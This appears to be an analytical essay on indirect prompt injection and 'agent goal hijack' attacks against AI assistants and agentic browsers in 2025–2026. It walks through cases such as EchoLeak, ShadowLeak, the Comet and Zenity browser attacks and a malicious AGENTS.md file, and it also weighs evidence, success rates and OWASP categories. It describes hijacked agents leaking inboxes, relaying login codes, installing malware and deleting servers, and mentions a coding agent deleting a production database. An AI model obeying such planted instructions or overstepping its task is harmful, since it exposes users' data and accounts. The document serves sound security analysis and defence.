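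In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user only after the data had left. In another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning. Zenity's shorter account, also called *PerplexedBrowser*, presents the late warning as evidence that detection isn't enough. Zenity sells software that monitors agents and blocks risky actions.

Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it on 4 December. The first fix, on 23 January 2026, stopped the assistant from opening local file addresses. Four days later, Zenity found that the assistant could still reach the files if the address had a different prefix. Perplexity issued another fix, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity bypassed the block twice, but Zenity's timeline lists only one bypass.

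The final fix is stronger than most of the repairs described so far because the browser's code blocks the assistant from these addresses whatever the model outputs. The first version of the fix, like Microsoft's link filter, recognised one form of an address but missed another.

Blocking access to local files didn't protect the user's online accounts. Zenity also showed that a calendar invitation could make Comet take over the user's account with the password manager 1Password. According to The Decoder, the assistant used the user's unlocked password vault in the browser. Perplexity and 1Password released fixes, but users had to turn some of them on, so those who kept the default settings remained exposed.

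### Beyond Comet

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026 to see which let an agent bypass the same-origin policy. In their attack, a hostile page shows another site's page in a frame, and the user asks for a summary. The agent reads both pages, includes the framed page's private content in the summary, and enters the summary into a form that submits itself to the attacker. The attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, when the agent could act on pages. It also requires the private page to allow other sites to frame it, which many sensitive sites don't.

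The study found the conditions for such an attack in Comet, Chrome with Gemini, and Claude for Chrome (Anthropic's browser extension), but did not include a complete attack on any of them. Brave's Leo, Microsoft Edge and Firefox were more restrictive, and their agents could also do less. This result favours Brave, which had no part in the study, and Microsoft, which helped fund it with gifts. The explanation given is plausible for both, since an agent that receives limited information about a page has less to leak.

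On 5 August 2026, Zenity presented its wider results at Black Hat. The researchers had found more than 20 flaws in products from five companies. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describe the main demonstrations:

| Product | Where the planted text was | What the agent did | The maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Calendar invitation | Gave the attacker control of the PC through its access to local files | Fixed |
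| ChatGPT Atlas | Comment on X | Sent phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts; ordered goods on Amazon | OpenAI says it released an update |
| Claude in Chrome | Email | Leaked the inbox, shared Google Drive files, and helped the attacker take over Slack and X accounts | Anthropic classified the reports as "informative" |
| Edge with Copilot | Calendar invitation | Opened a site that ran malware | Microsoft did not fix every flaw |
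| Chrome with Gemini | Not reported | Deleted servers in an Amazon cloud account | Google fixed every flaw reported to it |

The attacks on Atlas and Claude were zero-click by the usual standard. In the WhatsApp case, the user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X, and in the Claude case, the user asked for a summary of recent emails. SC Media doesn't report what the Edge and Chrome users asked for, so it is unclear whether those attacks also qualify.

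To take over the Slack and X accounts, the attacker started a login or password reset, and the agent watched Gmail for the verification code and passed it to the attacker. Brave had shown a similar attack on a different agent a year earlier. Emailed codes don't protect an account if the attacker can read the mailbox through the user's agent.

SecurityWeek compares the Atlas attacks with cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a hostile page makes the victim's browser send a request to another site where the victim is logged in. Websites can reject such requests by checking that they came from the site's own pages. That check doesn't help against an agent, because the agent opens the site's own page and clicks the real button. Trail of Bits makes a similar point in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) and recommends extending the same-origin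 policy to agents.

The products are hard to rank from these reports. SC Media thought only Chrome with Gemini did well, partly because Zenity had trouble making it open a malicious address. But The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) reports that Zenity found the most protections in Atlas, the only browser on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed their attack. The researchers were measuring different things, and a browser with many protections may also give its agent more power.

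The companies also disagreed about what counted as a flaw. SecurityWeek reported that the Atlas and Claude findings remained unpatched. An OpenAI spokesperson said that an update earlier in the year had addressed the issue, that the same protections covered the browser features in its new ChatGPT app, and that OpenAI would retire Atlas on 9 August. According to Notebookcheck, some makers described the behaviour as intended. Bargury said it was "not a bug we can patch away". That is true of an agent's ability to act across sites, but Perplexity's block on local files shows that a maker can limit some of what an agent can access.

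Attackers may have other ways to control these agents. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Comet and Atlas, into leaking credentials. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an attack published in September that affects the agents in Comet, Chrome, Edge and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. BragJack works through a malicious browser extension, so it is zero-click only if the victim has already installed one.

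## How much do these disclosures prove?

A published attack can be evidence that it worked at least once on a live product, that it works reliably, or that criminals use it. These claims differ greatly in strength, and the best-known attacks of 2025 support some better than others.

| Attack | Evidence that it worked, beyond the finder's own test | Success rate | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft confirmed the flaw and published it as a CVE | None published | Microsoft says it affected no customers |
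| ForcedLeak | Salesforce blocked the exit channel and regained the expired domain | None published | None reported |
| AgentFlayer on ChatGPT | Little, since the news of a patch also comes from Zenity | None published | None reported |
| ShadowLeak | OpenAI published much of the email and a test result | 100% (Radware), 50% (OpenAI) | None reported |
| Brave's attack on Comet | Perplexity acknowledged the flaw, and Trail of Bits had found similar ones | None published | None reported |

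All five attacks very probably worked at least once on the real product. As far as the published accounts show, the researchers played both the attacker and the targeted employee. In ForcedLeak and ShadowLeak they also chose an employee request that helped the attack, so nobody knows how often an ordinary employee would have triggered either theft.

### Who found the flaws, and who checked them

Aim, Noma, Zenity, Radware, Varonis and LayerX all sell security products, and several sell products specifically for AI systems. Brave doesn't, but it competes with Perplexity. So almost everything known about how these attacks worked comes from companies that benefit when readers worry about such attacks.

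Commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt that the attacks happened, because Microsoft or OpenAI would have had good reason to expose a company that invented one. It probably has more effect on claims about an attack, such as how severe it is, whether it counts as "zero-click" and whether criminals will soon use it. Noma's severity score and Radware's unsupported remark about active exploitation are examples.

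It also affects which results reach the public. A security company has little to gain from announcing that its attacks on an assistant failed. The disclosures therefore report successes, and nobody can work out from them what share of assistants is vulnerable or how much effort a typical attack takes. Radware's account of its failed emails is a welcome exception.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues list Michael Bargury, the Zenity technology chief who had presented the AgentFlayer findings four months earlier, among eleven members of the expert board that reviewed OWASP's agentic Top 10. He also co-leads OWASP's work on a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications included his endorsement alongside those of the project's sponsors.

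I would not make too much of this. The board also had members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute and Amazon, as well as two leaders of the AI red team at Microsoft, which made the product OWASP chose as its example of Agent Goal Hijack. The example came from Aim, and nothing published suggests that Bargury shaped the entry. Industry standards usually depend on people from the industry. Still, a company that sells protection for agents benefits when a respected body lists risks specific to agents, and the list's existence is weak evidence that those risks are distinct.

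The companies whose products failed had reason to play down the attacks, so their admissions are stronger evidence. Microsoft rated EchoLeak as more severe than the US vulnerability database did. OpenAI reported that an attack email matching much of Radware's worked half the time on ChatGPT. Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent. Trail of Bits was working for Perplexity when it made Comet send out a user's Gmail messages. Confirmation is weaker where the vendor disagreed with the finder. Perplexity saw no security impact in CometJacking, and Anthropic classified Zenity's reports on Claude as "informative".

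Some finders also published enough for others to check part of their work. Ravia gave the whole sequence for EchoLeak, including the list of sites that Copilot's page trusted, and Varonis later found another usable relay on that list. Noma published the limits on each form field, and Radware published its email. But outsiders can no longer repeat the attacks, because Copilot, Agentforce and ChatGPT run on their makers' servers, and each maker had repaired its product before the finder published. With installed software, a researcher could still set up the old version and test it.

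### "Not theoretical risks"

Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote of their examples, which include EchoLeak, "These are not theoretical risks." They called them the lived experience of the first organisations to adopt agents. That is fair for some entries, such as Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database. It is an odd description of EchoLeak, because no customer is known to have been affected.

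A scale proposed by Satoshi Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese institute RIKEN, helps to place the disagreement. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, studies a different danger, hidden instructions that lie dormant in an agent until something activates them, but his grades of evidence apply just as well here:

- a hypothesis without a reproducible observation;
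- a controlled demonstration on a system that researchers built for the purpose;
- an observation on a real, unmodified system, without proof of malicious use;
- a confirmed incident, in which somebody used a malicious artifact or harmed a real system outside the laboratory.

EchoLeak and the other 2025 thefts count as observations on a real system. OWASP is right that they are more than hypotheses, but its phrase "lived experience" suggests a confirmed incident, which no public evidence supports. Matsuoka also does not raise a grade just because a secondary source repeats a claim. That rule is useful for ForcedLeak, since dozens of news stories about it would still amount to one test by Noma.

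The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that no attacks occurred than it would be for ransomware, whose victims find out at once. A company hit by EchoLeak or ShadowLeak would have seen little or nothing unusual on its own network. Microsoft and OpenAI were in the best position to look for thefts, because their servers handled the requests. A few thefts could have gone unreported, but large-scale theft would have been harder to hide because the planted emails stay in victims' mailboxes.

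### What criminals were doing by 2026

In April 2026, Google reported the results of a search for planted instructions on the open web. It used Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. A program picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Many of these were articles about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the text seemed out of place, and people reviewed what remained.

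Most of the real injections were pranks or served the site owner's interests. Some site owners wanted assistants to change their tone, add context to a summary or recommend a business. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. A few pages tried to make an assistant delete files on the user's computer, but Google thought these attempts were unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet turned that research into large-scale operations.

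Google also repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the increase could be from a very small base.

Google's search of Common Crawl would have missed most of the 2025 attacks. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak arrived by email, ForcedLeak through a form that fed a private database, and AgentFlayer in a document. Brave's attack was on a public page, but it was a comment on a social media site, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Google also searched for well-known phrases. Aim got past Microsoft's classifier by writing as if to a human reader and never mentioning AI, and a similar page would probably have got past Google's first filter. So the attempts Google found may have been crude partly because its search was suited to finding crude ones. Google partly acknowledges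 this when it says its search may miss uncommon wording.

Others who searched the web reached similar conclusions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and three co-authors, 2026) reports working prompt injections on thousands of pages, most of them built from a few recurring templates. It describes a growing tension between automated readers and the sites they read, which fits Google's account of site owners resisting or courting AI. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, its researchers thought that the same templates on several domains pointed to organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

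By the summer there were clearer signs of criminal interest. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler, another security company, had found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes tools for such attacks that the email-security company Proofpoint had found on sale from about $150 a month. The listings are evidence of a market, but not much evidence that the tools work. Proofpoint thinks criminals have changed their methods less than many security leaders expected, because deceiving people still pays well, but that activity on criminal forums suggests criminals may turn to indirect injection next.

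The nearest thing to a confirmed attack on a user comes from one company, Forever Security, which reported catching a malicious file on a real customer's computer before it did meaningful damage. Coding agents look for and follow a file called AGENTS.md, which normally contains a developer's notes on how to work on a project. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, this one looked like engineering notes but told the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which let a thief act as a logged-in user. The researchers reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They never established how the file reached the Downloads folder and assumed that a compromised website put it there.

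If the account is accurate, somebody tried to use planted text to steal credentials from a real person, which is more than anyone has shown for the 2025 cases. The attack is also different because the agent is designed to treat that file as instructions, whereas an assistant that reads an email is supposed to treat it as information.

### How often hijacking works

The best public measurement of success rates comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* appeared in January 2025, before any of the attacks in the table became public. CAISI classes agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection.

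CAISI's staff used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and a bank, and gives an agent pretend tools in each. In every test, a user gives the agent an ordinary task. While working on it, the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instructions for a different, harmful task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. CAISI chose an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it had been among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

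The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this particular model, using a random sample of the workspace tasks. They tested these attacks on tasks they had set aside, to avoid measuring success only on the examples used to write them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for.

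This is probably the most useful result for judging the 2025 disclosures. The model was the same for both figures. The 11% alone would have made it look fairly robust, even though an attacker willing to experiment could have hijacked it easily. Radware's work on a commercial product followed the same pattern, with refusals at first and eventually an email that worked reliably. A low success rate for last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can resist an attacker who can open an account with it and practise.

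CAISI also compared five harmful tasks:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger;
- downloading and running a malicious program;
- sending a two-factor login code to a stranger;
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day;
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand.

Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate was high for the malicious program and low for file theft. The file task is the closest to the data thefts of 2025, but it takes many more steps than EchoLeak did, where the model only had to write an image address into its answer. I would guess that the length of the task explains much of the difference in success rates.

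When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 straight failures would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and almost every attack would have succeeded eventually. Since the average reached only 80%, some attacks must have failed on all 25 attempts. Repeating an attack helps when the model's responses vary, but does little when the model consistently refuses the same request.

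These numbers are a limited guide to live products. The tools and data were simulated, and Anthropic has replaced the model several times since. CAISI's agent also always encountered the planted text, while a real attacker needs the assistant to read it first. For EchoLeak, the chance of a theft is the chance that Copilot retrieves the email multiplied by the chance that the model then obeys it. Aim published neither figure, but if, hypothetically, Copilot retrieved the email for one question in five and the model then obeyed half the time, the attack would work on 10% of questions.

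Roesner and Kohlbrenner's 2026 tests of agentic browsers were independent but did not measure how often an attack succeeds. OpenAI reported a 50% success rate for the ShadowLeak email against its own commercial product, so that figure is not independent. Neither source can show whether the 81% has fallen.

### What "it worked every time" means

Radware's perfect record with ShadowLeak is hard to interpret without the number of trials. If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that n independent attempts all succeed is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the lowest rate reasonably compatible with a perfect record, meaning the rate that would produce such a record 5% of the time. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/n).

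| Successes in a row | 95% lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Ten successes in ten attempts support a claim that the attack works at least about three-quarters of the time. Supporting a claim that it works at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes in 59 attempts.

This also bears on the disagreement between Radware and OpenAI. If Radware ran its final test four times, a true rate of 50% would still be compatible with its perfect record. With five or more runs, 50% would fall below the bound, and a difference in the email or the model would better explain the disagreement. The calculation also assumes that Radware fixed its wording before it started counting. If it kept rewriting the email and stopped as soon as one version did well, the perfect record partly reflects when it stopped, and the true rate could be lower.

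An unreliable attack can still succeed if the attacker repeats it. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Email costs almost nothing to send, and stealing data from one employee in a hundred may be all the attacker wants.

The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent, as CAISI's repeated trials showed. If the 1% arises because one assistant in a hundred is set up in a way that always lets the attack through, and the rest always resist, then sending 100 emails to the same person gives the attacker a 1% chance of success, while sending one each to 100 people picked at random still gives 63%. Attackers who can reach many targets therefore benefit more reliably from repeated attempts than those who want one particular person. The calculation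 also ignores the possibility that the provider will notice a campaign and block it partway through.

A single verified success is enough to show that a flaw needs repair, so the success rates missing from the disclosures matter less for that decision than they seem to. They matter more for comparing products or for claiming that an assistant has become safer.

### OWASP's incident data

In August 2026, OWASP tried to connect its rankings of risks to language-model applications to recorded incidents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that it gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these records, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail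 to classify. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking, and that the risks had been purely theoretical when it made the first list.

The data count for a quarter of each ranking, and a vote among practitioners counts for the rest. The project leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data shouldn't override practitioners' judgement, but that a quarter is enough to move an entry when the data and the vote differ widely.

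Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but the incident record alone would have put it outside the top ten, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary that quotes the OWASP document. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP found it among the top risks by number of incidents.

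OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard against it that few clean cases reach the public databases. Invicti goes further and says low counts mean that the defences are working. This could be true, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely used the technique, if victims didn't notice, or if the databases recorded the cases under another heading. The last explanation is plausible because Microsoft described EchoLeak as a flaw that disclosed information through command injection, so a classifier could reasonably have filed it under Sensitive Information Disclosure. ForcedLeak doesn't appear to have a CVE number, so a search of CVE records would miss it. The disclosures are also evidence against the claim that the defences are working, since researchers kept getting past them after a few changes of wording.

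The total of 7,714 also can't show how often criminals attack AI systems, because a vulnerability database records flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. A record like EchoLeak's can enter the collection as an incident even though Microsoft reports no victims. OWASP calls the records real-world incidents, which may lead readers to mistake the total for a count of attacks.

The data also can't be used to separate goal hijacking from prompt injection. OWASP sorted the records into the ten categories of its list for language-model applications, which include Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency but not Agent Goal Hijack, so an attack that redirected an agent had to go under one of the existing categories. Invicti says the 2026 entry for Prompt Injection now covers the wider damage an injected agent can do, so such attacks would fit naturally there. The vote and the record agree most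 clearly on Excessive Agency, as Bargury rightly says. But that category covers systems with more power than their task requires, including those that go wrong without an attacker, so its rise doesn't show that hijacking has become more common.

A separate public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, comes closer to supporting the comparison. It lists more than 7,000 disclosed incidents and maps each to both OWASP lists, though nothing on the site identifies it as the collection behind the 2026 ranking. A researcher could use it to count the attacks labeled as goal hijacking but not as prompt injection. But that count would mostly measure how the curators understand the two definitions, because incident records rarely describe what the agent was trying to do before and after the attack.

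## Are these attacks new, or prompt injection under another name?

The phrase "goal hijacking" is three years older than OWASP's agentic list and originally named one kind of prompt injection. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied two attacks, goal hijacking and prompt leaking, on GPT-3, then the most widely used commercial language model. They found that simple handwritten inputs could divert the model from its task.

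In a typical case, a developer tells the model to correct the grammar of whatever sentence the user types. The user types an order to ignore that instruction and print a particular phrase, and the attack succeeds if the model prints it. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which describes experiments from 2022, calls this goal hijacking, and uses "prompt leaking" for attacks that make the model print its own instructions. The attacker was the user, the model had no tools, and the only effect was a line of text on the attacker's screen.

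The meaning of "goal hijacking" then widened. In *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the term covers attempts to redirect a model's original objective "towards a new goal desired by the attacker". Lakera summarises ASI01 as manipulating instructions to "redirect an agent's objectives or decision pathways". The main differences are that the newer definition adds decision pathways and applies to an agent rather than a language model.

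### Indirect injection in 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing, and showed that an attacker could instead leave instructions in material the system was likely to retrieve. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own chat application, which could search, fetch URLs, read and send email, look through an address book and store notes. Most people would now call that application an agent, but Greshake and colleagues used "agent", "LLM" and "model" interchangeably.

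Several of their demonstrations closely resemble attacks that researchers later carried out on finished products:

| Demonstration in 2023 | Later attack that resembles it |
|---|---|
| Bing Chat, in the browser's sidebar, follows hidden text on the page the user is viewing | Brave's attack on Comet |
| Bing Chat coaxes a name out of the user and puts it into a link's address | The version of EchoLeak that needed a click |
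| The model fetches new instructions from the attacker's server at each request | Reprompt |
| The model saves part of the planted text in its memory and follows it again in a later session | ZombieAgent |
| An email assistant forwards the planted message to the user's contacts | ZombieAgent, although there the attacker's server sent the messages |

The comparison slightly overstates what the older work showed. Apart from Bing Chat and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, the targets were the researchers' own applications, whose tools returned prepared content and couldn't reach real systems. Some demonstrations started with a model already compromised by planted text, and the results are individual examples without success rates. Getting similar attacks past the defences of a finished product, as researchers did in 2025, is harder. Still, the 2023 work on indirect prompt injection already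 included the features that vendors now present as special to agents (tool calls, memory, and spread from one system to the next).

A few months later, data theft from an email assistant was familiar enough to be a passing example in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). In the example, a malicious third party feeds data to a virtual assistant that reads and writes the user's emails. The data hijacks the assistant, which then sends the emails out. The paper calls this prompt injection.

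### Theft through links and images

The method EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and AgentFlayer use to send data out is about as old. Greshake and colleagues listed several ways for a model to send data to an attacker, including a search query, a direct request to a web address, and a link that the model persuades the user to click. They also cited an exploit that could leak a user's ChatGPT conversation through a prompt planted in text the user copied from the attacker's website. An image can send the data without a click, and Rehberger reported that kind of theft to OpenAI in early 2023.

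Willison says people had already seen such thefts in a dozen products, but he doesn't list them, so his claim is hard to check. His description mentions a link that the victim clicks, so some of those attacks may have required more action from the victim than EchoLeak did.

The defences that Aim bypassed are better evidence of the technique's age than anyone's count. Microsoft probably built a classifier, a link filter and a list of permitted image sites around Copilot because it expected the attack, and OpenAI had added url_safe for the same reason.

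### The argument for a new category

Supporters of the new category can accept most of this history. Lakera holds that the agentic list extends the older one and that the vulnerability itself "remains". Like Bhavsar and colleagues, Lakera bases its argument on what happens after the injection. A planted sentence can enter an agent's planning. The agent then calls tools under valid credentials, may store its actions in memory, and may pass the result to other agents that trust it.

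Lakera gives the example of a finance agent that prepares a transfer through an approved payment service. The credentials are valid, and the agent's memory falsely records that somebody has already checked the destination account. A chatbot with the same false note in its context could only have told an employee the wrong account number, and the employee might have noticed. This is a real difference, and Noma made a similar point when it called the attack surface of agents fundamentally different. Sotiropoulos and colleagues likewise dated the change to when AI began taking actions.

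Two other vendors draw a sharper but less convincing distinction, which makes goal hijack look new by defining prompt injection too narrowly. Snyk's *Agent goal hijack*, a short course for programmers, calls goal hijack a vulnerability "unique to autonomous AI systems" that redirects behaviour over several steps, whereas prompt injection alters a single output. Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems, also limits prompt injection to a single response. But in the 2023 tests, Bing Chat followed the planted instruction throughout a conversation, and if the user didn't give a name the first time, it could ask again later.

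Adversa includes one route to goal hijacking, tampering with an agent's configuration or environment, that most people would not consider prompt injection. An intruder who edits an agent's settings file changes the agent's objective without planting anything in the material it reads for a task. ASI01 may be broader than LLM01 in this respect, but none of the 2025 thefts worked this way.

OWASP distinguished its two lists in August 2026, when it revised the older one, for language-model applications. According to Invicti, the older list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor, with tools to call, memory between sessions and consequences downstream. This distinction is clearer than anything in the 2025 launch post, but the same revision widened the Prompt Injection entry to include persistence in memory and the greater damage an injected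 agent can do. The older entry therefore now includes the features that were supposed to distinguish goal hijack.

The distinction between component and actor classifies systems rather than attacks. If an attacker sent the same email to two companies, it would fall under LLM01 at the company with a simple assistant and under ASI01 at the company with an agent. That works for checklists, since each company can pick the list that matches what it has built, but it is a weak reason to think that the two companies faced different threats.

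### The argument for the old one

Willison attributes all these attacks to models reading everyone's text in a single input. He compares them to SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. He saw no new pattern in EchoLeak and no need for Aim's term for it, "LLM scope violation". His reasoning applies just as well to "Agent Goal Hijack", but that is an inference, because he wrote six months before OWASP published its agentic list.

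CAISI reached the same view, although its staff were writing specifically about agents and used the word "hijacking" throughout. They called the problem the "latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem", which is the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. On this view, even prompt injection is a new name for an older problem.

Reddy and Gujral supply the most detailed evidence, because they matched the steps of EchoLeak to entries on two OWASP lists that existed well before the attack, the 2023 list for language-model applications and the 2021 list for ordinary web applications.

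| Step in EchoLeak | 2023 list for language-model applications | 2021 list for web applications |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email brings in hidden instructions | Prompt Injection | Injection |
| Copilot retrieves the email for an employee's question | Excessive Agency | Broken Access Control; Insecure Design |
| The answer contains an outside link | Insecure Output Handling | Injection; Insecure Design |
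| The answer contains an outside image | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Server-Side Request Forgery, if a server fetches the image |
| Teams fetches the attacker's address | Insecure Output Handling; Sensitive Information Disclosure | Server-Side Request Forgery; Insecure Design |
| Copilot leaves the email out of its references | Overreliance, possibly Insecure Output Handling | Security Logging and Monitoring Failures |

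Server-side request forgery is an old attack in which someone gets a server to fetch an address they choose, as Aim did with Teams. Most of the other matches are reasonable too. The oddest is Excessive Agency for the retrieval step. Copilot searched the mailbox because an employee had asked a question, and the fault Reddy and Gujral describe, that outside mail ended up next to internal files, has more to do with access than agency.

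The mapping puts every step of EchoLeak under a heading, but categories as broad as Insecure Design could cover some part of almost any attack. Reddy and Gujral also couldn't have chosen ASI01, which didn't exist when they did their work, about two months after the disclosure. Their paper is weak support for the view that nothing was new, because it also calls EchoLeak a "new type of AI-specific exploit". They write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed breaches in the real world. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 reports on Bing Chat and ChatGPT, and EchoLeak wasn't a confirmed breach either, since no customer is known to have lost data.

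### Were these ordinary web errors?

One could also set both names aside and blame the web engineering. In EchoLeak, a filter missed one way of writing a link, and a trusted Microsoft service fetched any address it received. In ForcedLeak, Salesforce trusted a domain that it no longer owned. In AgentFlayer, OpenAI trusted a storage service that anyone can rent. Fixing any one of these faults would have stopped that particular theft, although the model would still have obeyed the attacker. Salesforce and Microsoft evidently thought along these lines, since the repairs they described were mostly to the exit channel.

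This reading fits the other two attacks less well. ShadowLeak relied on a tool that would open an address on the attacker's server. This resembles server-side request forgery, except that the model itself initiated the request and filled in the private data. Brave's attack on Comet sent out the stolen login code in a Reddit comment, and posting comments is a normal use of Reddit. The attack also exploited a web quirk by adding a full stop to the end of Perplexity's address, but this only helped to trigger the login code.

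A cause is "decisive" in this sense if the theft would have failed without it, so the injection was decisive too. The case for naming the attacks after the injection is that it recurs while the web faults change. Microsoft closed the relay through Teams, and a year later Varonis found one through Bing. Salesforce checked the addresses in its agents' output, but Zenity got data out through the domain name system. Each time, planted or attacker-supplied text had to steer the model.

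OWASP classes the web faults under Improper Output Handling. Invicti reports that this entry in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list explicitly covers software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's output, which is what happens in the last stage of EchoLeak. The same edition moved the entry from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list.

### Five tests

Whether the 2025 thefts needed an agent is easier to judge by taking the claims about agents one at a time. Each of these questions isolates something that supporters of the new category say is different:

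- Would the attack work on a system that only retrieves text and answers?
- Did the planted text choose or order the tool calls?
- Did the attacker's task replace the user's task, or was it merely added?
- Did the effect outlast one response, so that it influenced what the assistant did with a later request?
- Did the data leave through output that the user's software displayed, or through an action by the assistant?

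In the table, AgentFlayer means Zenity's attack on ChatGPT, and Comet means Brave's attack through a Reddit comment.

| Attack | Works on a system that only retrieves and answers? | Planted text caused tool calls? | User's task | Effect outlasted one response? | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | No | Added to | No | Displayed image |
| ForcedLeak | In part | Probably | Added to | No | Displayed image |
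| AgentFlayer | Not for the keys | Yes | Replaced | No | Displayed image |
| ShadowLeak | Not as built | Yes | Added to | No | Page visit |
| Comet | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Posted comment |

Several of these entries are open to argument.

EchoLeak's "no" for tool calls depends on what counts as a tool call. The model only wrote text, and the browser and then the Teams server fetched the attacker's address, as they would for any image. Reddy and Gujral write in their conclusion that Copilot could issue network requests, but by their own step-by-step account the client software made the request. They also claim that the email made Copilot open internal files, which would matter here, but Ravia's account contradicts this.

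The verdict on ForcedLeak is "in part" because a system without tools could still have leaked whatever the employee's question had retrieved. If that question had returned fifty leads, the planted text could have sent out fifty addresses with no further query. But the employee asked about only one lead, and the verdict includes "probably" because there is little published evidence that the planted text then made the agent look up others.

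The AgentFlayer entry on retrieval is similar. A system that only summarised the uploaded document could have leaked that document and perhaps the conversation, but it would have had no reason to search for the file containing the keys. Without that search, the attacker would have gained little of value.

ShadowLeak as built used a tool to visit a page, but it could have worked without one if the report page had displayed images from any site. The employee's details were already in front of the model, so the email could have asked for an image instead. OpenAI's check on images prevented this. The attack needed a tool because OpenAI had partly closed the older route, which gives some support to the view that tools open new ones.

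The least certain column is whether the agent still did the user's task. EchoLeak's victim received an answer, though it concealed a source, and ShadowLeak's user was meant to receive a report. In ForcedLeak the attacker arguably had no separate task, because the theft was contained in the questions that the employee had told the agent to answer. Only AgentFlayer clearly replaced the user's task, since its planted text told ChatGPT that the request for a summary had been a mistake. The steps that Brave listed for the Comet attack don't include giving the user a summary, but the list may leave out harmless steps. This uncertainty doesn't affect CAISI's tests, which count an attack as successful whether or not the agent also does what the user asked.

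The column on lasting effects counts only attacks that keep influencing the assistant after the request ends, which may look too strict. The email in EchoLeak stayed in the mailbox and the text in ForcedLeak stayed in the database, so a later question could have brought either back. But neither changed the assistant itself, and the planted text had to work again each time. The code stolen through Comet would have let an attacker into the account long after the browsing session ended, as a stolen password would, but without any continuing influence on the agent. ShadowLeak is closer to the border because Deep Research takes many steps over many minutes to answer one request. The influence lasted through those steps and ended with the report. ZombieAgent, which Radware developed later, passes this test because it changed what ChatGPT did in new conversations.

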